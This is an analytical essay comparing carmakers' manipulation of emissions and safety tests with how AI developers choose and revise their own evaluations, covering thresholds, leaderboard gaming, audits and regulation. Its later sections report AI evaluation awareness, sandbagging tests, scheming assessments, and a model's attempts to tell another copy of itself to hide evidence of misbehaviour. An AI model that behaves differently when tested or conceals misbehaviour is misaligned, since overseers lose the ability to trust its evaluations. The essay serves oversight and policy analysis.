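Since 2021, the largest check has been a meter in every new car that automatically records how much fuel the car uses and how far it travels. Garages and inspectors read the meter if the owner consents, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Because the meters record actual driving, nobody has to guess which test conditions are realistic.

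Data from the meters arrive slowly, though. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) covers about 42 per cent of the relevant cars registered in 2021, but only 13 per cent of those from 2023, because newer cars have had fewer visits to a garage. Cars that report wirelessly also tend to be more expensive, which could skew the early figures. Wireless reporting is compulsory for new models approved since 29 November 2026. The meters measure only fuel and energy, so they can't show whether a car emits too much NOx.

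### What the new tests achieved

Between 2017 and 2020 a new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, replaced the old cycle and immediately made official figures more realistic. According to Díaz and colleagues, cars registered in 2018 emitted 30 per cent more CO₂ on the road than in the laboratory if their official figures came from the old cycle, and about 8 per cent more if they came from the new test.

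Then the gap began to grow again. Drivers' own records show a gap of about 12 per cent for 2023 cars, with no further increase in 2024. The on-board meters show a larger gap, which rose from 18 per cent for 2021 cars to 19 per cent for 2023 cars. Company cars may explain the difference between the two sources, because people tend to drive them faster and with less concern for fuel. An earlier Commission report put the gap for 2021 higher still, at 23.7 per cent for petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

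A gap of 19 per cent is much better than one of 30 or 40. But while the official average emissions of new cars that burn fuel, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, Díaz and colleagues estimate that their real emissions fell by only 1 per cent. Nearly all the real reduction in the fleet's emissions came from people buying electric cars.

The road test appears to have worked much better for NOx. Roadside measurements in European cities have found far lower NOx emissions from diesels that had to pass it than from earlier Euro 6 diesels. The road test tightened the conditions for the pollutant with the worst discrepancy between laboratory and road. CO₂ is still tested only in the laboratory, with the meters as a check afterwards.

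### Plug-in hybrids

The largest remaining gap comes from an assumption. A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery or on an engine, so its official CO₂ figure depends on how much of each the regulator expects. The expected electric share is called the utility factor. If the car emits nothing on its battery and e grams per kilometre on its engine, and the utility factor is u, then

official CO₂ = (1 − u) × e

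If e is 190 and u is 87 per cent, the official figure is about 25 grams. If owners drive only a quarter of the distance on electricity, the car emits about 143 grams, nearly six times as much, even though the laboratory measured everything correctly.

Those invented numbers are close to the latest averages. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group T&E, uses official EU data from 220,000 cars registered in 2024. Plug-in hybrids emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the test. Conventional cars emitted 169. Compared with the year before, plug-in hybrids' road emissions rose from 138 grams to 145, while their test emissions fell from 28 to 24.

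Research institutes that don't campaign on the issue have found much the same. In Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, which covers about a million cars from 2021 to 2023, real emissions are three to five times the official figures, mainly because the cars travel so little on electricity.

Carmakers don't control whether people plug their cars in, but they benefit from the official assumption about how often people do, because each plug-in hybrid lowers the average emissions figure on which the EU judges them. Díaz and colleagues also found large differences between brands. Mercedes plug-in hybrids from 2023 emitted about seven times their official figure and Toyota's about three and a half times, which suggests that the cars' design matters as well as drivers' habits.

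The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. According to T&E, the carmakers' association was lobbying in autumn 2026 to cancel the second step. Although regulators now have measurements from hundreds of thousands of cars showing that the assumption is wrong, they still have to negotiate over whether to use them.

### Making a bad result useful

Carmakers sometimes benefit from a high emissions figure. The EU set its CO₂ target for 2025 as a 15 per cent cut from each company's starting point under the new test, so a high starting point made the target easier to meet. A company with a starting point of 110 grams had to reach 93.5. If it could raise its starting point to 120, it only had to reach 102, which removed about half of the required cut.

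T&E's *Ending the cheating and collusion* warned that companies planned to test cars under both procedures during the changeover. They would aim for low figures on the old procedure, which still determined whether they met their current targets, and high figures on the new one. In July 2018 the Commission reported signs that some were doing this, for example by starting tests with a partly empty battery or with the stop-start system switched off. The CO₂ figures they declared were on average 4.5 per cent higher than the measured ones. The EU responded by basing the starting point on measured values instead.

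An AI developer could have a similar motive if a rule were based on how much more capable each new model was than the last. The developer would then want the old model to score high and the new one to score low.

### Daihatsu and Toyota

The best-known recent cases come from Japan and mostly concern crash safety and engine power, not exhaust fumes. In 2023 Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, admitted that it had altered the door linings of cars it submitted for side-impact tests. An outside panel then found 174 more irregularities, which affected 64 models and dated back as far as 1989. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer because the sensors that would trigger them in a real crash weren't ready. The panel blamed much of this on development schedules that left no time to fail a test. Daihatsu halted shipments of all its models in December 2023.

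In January 2024 another company in the group, Toyota Industries, admitted that it had measured the power of diesel engines using different control software from that in the engines it sold, which made the results look more consistent. Volkswagen had done something similar, but its software was in customers' cars, so road tests could have exposed it at any time. Toyota Industries used its special software only in the laboratory, so to detect it an inspector would have had to compare the engine on the test bench with one from the production line.

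Toyota admitted in June 2024 that it had broken the certification rules on seven models. When one engine missed its target power, engineers adjusted its control software and reported the result of the second attempt. In another case, they crashed an 1,800-kilogram barrier into the back of a car when the rules called for 1,100 kilograms. Toyota pointed out that the heavier barrier made the test harder, and it was probably right that the car was safe. But the transport ministry had no way to know that until it learned which barrier Toyota had used.

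## Have AI developers changed tests or thresholds in their own favour?

In the clearest known case, an AI developer submitted a flattering version of its model to a popularity ranking to get a high score. Developers have also loosened their own safety rules, sometimes days before a release, and at least one has relied on staff judgement once its models became too capable for the planned tests. Public evidence does not show that any developer did these things to get a particular dangerous model past its safety checks.

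### Meta's special version of Llama 4

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popularity. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by D points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 100 points, for example, it should win about 64 per cent of the time.

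In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised a rating of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in the fine print that Meta had earned the rating with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public.

LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer and said it would update its policies, although Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. LMArena then ranked the public version, which came below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts it in 32nd place.

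A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Meta had earlier denied a separate rumour that it trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, and LeCun's remark does not contradict that denial.

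The rating of 1417 was accurate for the model that was tested. Toyota Industries did something similar when it measured the power of engines that ran different software from the ones it sold.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies had been testing unreleased models on LMArena. It counted 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard between January and March 2025. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. A company didn't have to publish the scores of versions it never released, so it could test many and release whichever did best.

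To see how much testing several versions might help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulation is less useful because its reported results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

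LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. LMArena also points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even contest into a 52 per cent chance of winning, and expects even that to disappear as new visitors vote. It says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. But it agreed that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

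LMArena is right that new votes correct for luck, since they will pull the ratings of two identical copies together. But a version that actually suits LMArena's visitors better, as Maverick's experimental version apparently did, will keep its advantage. The independent researcher Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address this advantage, since companies that can submit dozens of versions and publish only the best have a strong incentive to game the system.

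Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they could not show that Meta chose the best one or measure how much Meta gained.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer would pick the lowest-scoring version instead, and could do so in private. This would also be harder to catch. Anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the version on LMArena, but outsiders usually can't get the early copy, or the copy without safeguards, that a safety evaluator used.

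Choosing the version with the lowest score can also be legitimate. A developer that trains several versions and releases the least dangerous one has made a safer choice, as long as the low score reflects what that version can do rather than luck or weak elicitation.

### Anthropic's changing rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. The company has revised it eight times since September 2023 and publishes a list of changes with each version. Most of the cases here concern Anthropic partly because these lists make them easy to find, so this is not evidence that Anthropic behaves worse than its competitors.

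Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the full list. These changes matter most here:

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Nearest major release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Run tests specified in advance, every three months | Argue that the model is far enough below the threshold, every six months | One week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
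| May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Security need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | Do not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Carry out the company's own safety plans, and recommend stricter ones for the whole industry | Three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 |
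| July 2026 | Threshold for AI research: AI doubles the pace of progress | The same, but only if progress is also twice as fast as it has ever been without much help from AI | Four weeks after Claude Fable 5 |

Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping prespecified tests in 2024. Fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Both reasons are fair, and requiring an argument that the model is safe rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. But under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and another senior employee decide whether the argument is good enough.

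When Anthropic announced the 2024 changes, it also admitted that it had not fully followed the old rules. According to its log of policy updates, it finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced the tasks that the policy had specified for testing autonomy. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Others were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

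Anthropic thought the replacement tasks were better and the lapses posed minimal risk. It may be right, but weak elicitation lowers scores, and nobody outside the company can check what the original tasks would have shown. The new policy also relaxed two of the rules Anthropic had not met, doubling the interval between evaluations and replacing the sixfold margin with informal estimates.

The May 2025 change had the most awkward timing. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the stricter security standard it had just narrowed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements the week before it announced it was applying them. Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that insiders stealing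 the model would do little to change that threat. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been equally reasonable six months earlier.

Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because developers release models so often. If a developer releases one every eight weeks, a policy change on a random date has a one in four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release.

### Version 3 and the threshold for AI research

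The biggest change came in February 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

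In its announcement, Anthropic said that capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also worried that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

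GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It also fears that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A company that openly drops a promise is easier to hold to account than one that quietly reinterprets it, though the promise is lost in both cases.

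Anthropic has also changed its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the pace of progress. This is probably harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. If normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective computing power each year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year.

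In the July revision, Anthropic addressed a case in which AI tools double the pace of progress while a chip shortage halves it, so progress continues at its usual speed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. The definition fits that purpose, but it also means that a developer could rely heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

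If Anthropic hoped to avoid the threshold, it did not do so for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus, amended on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

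Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In August, it had also raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, after finding a gap in its safeguards against biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that adjusted its standards only to keep releasing models would have avoided all three steps, although companies can also face penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus.

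### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced the first version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. Under the old version, OpenAI had tracked persuasion as one of the main risks. It dropped persuasion from the new version and said it would handle it through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. This change probably didn't permit any release that the old policy would have blocked, because OpenAI had been rating its models "medium" for persuasion, and the old policy allowed the release of models with that rating.

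OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models without including this in its list of changes. Fine-tuned versions are copies with extra training on particular tasks, and testing them is one of the stronger forms of elicitation.

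Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for a related risk in September 2025, about eight weeks before it released Gemini 3. The threshold covers models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Developers sometimes tighten their rules shortly before a release, so counting only the relaxations gives a misleading picture.

### When a model outgrows the test

A test does little to rule out a danger once models pass nearly all of it. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

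METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the survey's main question asked whether the model could do the job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45 per cent, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely.

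Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to staff whose answers implied more risk, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

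Anthropic didn't question the people who had given the answer that cleared the model, so the follow-ups could only move the result in the model's favour. METR's guidelines treat a similar pattern as a warning sign when an evaluator reruns failed tasks. The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers, since it mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR, which read only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

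METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, months after release, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also gained less from the survey than it might seem. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that the model was unlikely to pursue harmful goals of its own, and it published a report on that risk anyway. Anthropic explained in its log that it did so because ruling out the threshold had become "more subjective than we would like".

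Anthropic handled the same problem differently in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for a clear answer.

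By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had also reached their ceiling, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When a developer relies on judgement instead of a score, critics have no fixed number to check its conclusions against. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the risk report without changing its conclusions.

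### When the model recognises the test

A model can also affect the result through evaluation awareness, which means recognising, or appearing to recognise, that someone is testing it. To test GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, Apollo Research gave it an incentive to get fewer than half of its questions right. Apollo then compared the results with runs without that incentive.

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly despite the incentive to underperform, so it did not sandbag. But it showed at least moderate signs of recognising the test in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive, compared with 0 per cent of those without it. Sometimes it named the type of evaluation.

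GPT-5.5 might answer honestly whatever the incentive, or it may have done so because it recognised that it was being tested. The 0 per cent figure suggests that the model recognised the test from the incentive, in which case an ordinary capability test might not have this problem. However, Apollo could count only the awareness that the model stated.

The parallel with Volkswagen's defeat device is only partial, because GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising the test but still got the answers right. Volkswagen also installed its software deliberately, while a language model could learn to behave differently during tests as an unintended side effect of training.

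Even a developer acting in good faith could select a model that does well in safety tests because it recognises them. Suppose the developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that misbehaves least in the tests. That version might be the best behaved, or it might be the best at recognising tests, and the published results would look the same either way.

This makes good results harder to interpret. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) than the comparison models. METR observed the same model reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported the model's attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer of these signs, because they might have learned to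 avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle the question, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What private protocols hide

The table grades each case on two questions, because a developer can change its rules without changing any verdict.

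| Case | Did the developer choose or change the conditions? | Did this improve its result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's special version of Llama 4 | Shown | Shown |
| Meta's 27 private versions | Shown | Plausible, but their scores are private |
| Anthropic's departures from its test rules, 2024 | Shown | Plausible, since weak elicitation lowers scores |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | Shown | Plausible, but nobody outside knows whether it would have met the old one |
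| Anthropic's version 3, February 2026 | Shown | Unproven |
| Anthropic's revised threshold for AI research, July 2026 | Shown | Unproven, and Anthropic declared the threshold met in November |
| Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 | Shown | Plausible for the survey, but METR reached the same conclusion from other evidence |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion, April 2025 | Shown | Unproven |
| GPT-5.5's evaluation awareness | Unproven | Unproven, since the model answered correctly |

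To show that a developer moved a threshold so that a model would pass, an outsider would need the old threshold, the new one, and the scores the developer had seen when it made the change. Published safety policies usually include both thresholds. Developers normally keep the scores private, along with the dates on which staff learned them.

Private thresholds also make it hard for a developer that hasn't changed them to show that it hasn't. OpenAI kept its gpt-oss thresholds private, so METR could not tell whether OpenAI had changed them, and a denial alone would not have settled the question.

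The lack of proven cases in safety testing is only weak evidence of good conduct. Researchers could measure how common outcome switching was in drug trials because they could compare published articles with the original protocols. They cannot do the same for dangerous-capability evaluations because developers have published too few dated protocols.

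## What do laws and public pledges say about who sets the tests?

Developers publish few dated protocols because hardly anyone requires them to. Most recent laws and pledges let a developer write its own protocol and choose the outside evaluator, if they call for one. They differ more in what the developer must disclose and what it must do when it changes its rules.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until Europe has an official standard, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

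Under the code, the developer designs its own tests. It also sorts risks into tiers, decides which tiers are unacceptable, and justifies those decisions in a safety framework. But the code limits how weak the tests can be. The developer must put at least as much effort into drawing out the model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools and more computing time. It must also guard against the model deliberately scoring low. A developer could still argue about what resources a realistic attacker would have, but it would struggle to justify testing the model with only a basic prompt and a very small budget.

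The code also calls for tests by qualified independent evaluators, whom the developer appoints. One of two exemptions covers a developer that started looking early but could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after leaving a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is sensible because few organisations can do the work, but a developer might also get no applicants because it offered poor terms.

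A developer is also exempt if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that already counts as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks, which the developer can run itself. Weak elicitation could make the new model's score too low, and the developer could then avoid an outside test that might have revealed the weak elicitation.

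The developer normally has to report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before releasing a model. The report describes the tasks, elicitation and scoring, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer also has to justify its choice of outside evaluator, or the lack of one. No American law or pledge requires this much detail about a protocol. But the developer writes the report after the tests, and the public may get only a summary.

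A developer that changes its framework has to record what changed, when and why, but is not required to record which scores its staff had already seen.

The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model without the developer's agreement if the developer's information is inadequate or the office suspects a serious risk. The office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer would not choose the tests or the evaluator in such a case, but the power is meant for investigations, not for every release.

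### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have laws on advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the main requirements of Illinois's SB 315 start in January 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an outside audit. California's law came first, and Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how the state applies it will matter well beyond California.

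The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk. The developer must have thresholds, but it decides what they are and which tests to use. California's wording is almost identical.

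The framework must also describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but a developer in California or New York could presumably write that it rarely uses them. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In Illinois, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved, but it can wait until the day it releases the model. Giving a model to an evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to disclose anything when an outside test starts. The public may first hear of a test after the developer has the results and has decided to release the model.

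The rule on changes also allows disclosure after the fact. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic published its narrower security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, but under a 30-day rule it could have waited until three weeks after the release. By contrast, a drug company that wants to keep its agreement with the FDA has to get written consent before it changes a trial's endpoint.

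California, New York and Illinois can all penalise developers. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that picked a weak test and reported it accurately would probably avoid a penalty, although a prosecutor could argue that calling the result reassuring was misleading.

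### What an Illinois auditor will check

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer picks and pays the auditor, as European carmakers did with their technical services, but the law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor needs relevant experience, including work with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to name the people involved and explain how the auditor handled conflicts of interest.

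The auditor also gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy.

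These are strong rules, but they cover an audit of compliance with the law, and the auditor doesn't have to test the model. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model's hacking ability with at least 50 million tokens per task, and the auditor finds that it used only 10 million. The law requires the developer to follow its framework, so the auditor would have to report the shortfall if it was material and explain the developer's reasons. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, 10 million tokens might have been enough.

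A developer that commits to a precise protocol gives the auditor more possible violations to find than one that stays vague. Critics can point out vagueness in a published framework, and the auditor can recommend better procedures for complying with the law. But the audit requirement doesn't oblige the developer to specify budgets, harnesses or model versions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

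1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

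Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

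The companies appear to be writing the minimum standards themselves. In the White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories "committed to having in place" the standards, with no mention of an outside drafter. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. It isn't clear whether they will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

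Under these deadlines, a company can sign its auditor's contract a month before it has the standards that the auditor will check. An auditor hired that early could usefully object to a weak draft while the company can still change it, but if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides how they are intended to operate, so this resembles the Illinois audit without the legal conditions on who may carry it out. A company could ask its auditor to examine its dangerous-capability evaluations, since the accord's first layer covers capabilities, but it could also give the auditor a much narrower task.

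Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules require audits about as strict as the state's. A voluntary pledge that doesn't define an auditor would presumably not qualify.

### The criticism from auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the best-developed criticism of the accord. She objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, does the testing and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system.

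Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who qualifies to do them could bring it business. She discloses this interest, and her argument doesn't depend on it, since the same concern arose with Europe's system for approving cars.

A second critic has a similar interest. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such undercutting hurts careful auditors' business, but it also endangers the public, because a developer free to shop around can hire the auditor that asks the fewest questions.

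In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which predates the accord, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The center is a civil liberties group and does not sell audits.

Others are more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas Europe took more than six years to get from a working group on its road test for cars to a binding limit. A quick pledge could be worth having even with poor definitions, if the companies tighten them later.

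### Government reviews and other pledges

The US government also tests models itself. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release (CGTN, 2026). Trump then ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by 1 August. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details before a White House briefing that week, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

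*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government then kept the framework private. Semafor had warned that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the framework. There is a good case for hiding test questions, but it is much harder to justify hiding who chooses the tests, what score counts as dangerous, and whether a developer can negotiate over either.

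Some chief executives have also promised to host embedded assessments, which give outside evaluators employee-like access, such as METR now has at Anthropic. These promises leave most of the protocol undecided, since GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still treats scope, timing, terms and disclosure as open design questions.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

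### Rules for evaluators, but few for protocols

| Instrument | Who writes the protocol? | Who picks and pays the evaluator? | Must the plan be fixed or disclosed before testing? | What happens if it changes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | The developer, with minimum standards for elicitation | The developer picks; the code doesn't settle who pays | No public plan; the regulator sees the framework, then a detailed report after testing | The developer records the change, date and reason in its framework |
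| California and New York | The developer | No outside evaluator required | The framework is public, but need not contain a test plan | The developer publishes a changed framework and its reasons; in California it has 30 days |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer picks and pays an auditor, under conflict-of-interest rules | As in California and New York | As in California; from 2028 the auditor also reports material departures from the framework |
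| White House accord | The companies | The company picks; the accord doesn't define independence | No | No stated consequences |
| US government reviews | Apparently the government | The government | The framework is private | Not public |

Illinois has the most detailed rules about the outsider, covering its skills, finances, conflicts of interest and access to documents. Illinois has no comparable rules about which copy of the model the developer tests, how many attempts the model gets, or how to score a run in which the model cheats. The EU code regulates elicitation, but a developer can still settle most of the details privately and describe them afterwards.

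A developer could therefore hire a scrupulous auditor, provide every document the auditor requests, and receive an accurate report that the developer had followed its own plan. If the plan allowed ten attempts at a dangerous task that the model completes one time in twenty, the test would still miss the danger more than half the time.

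## What should a protocol fix before testing begins, and how should changes be handled?

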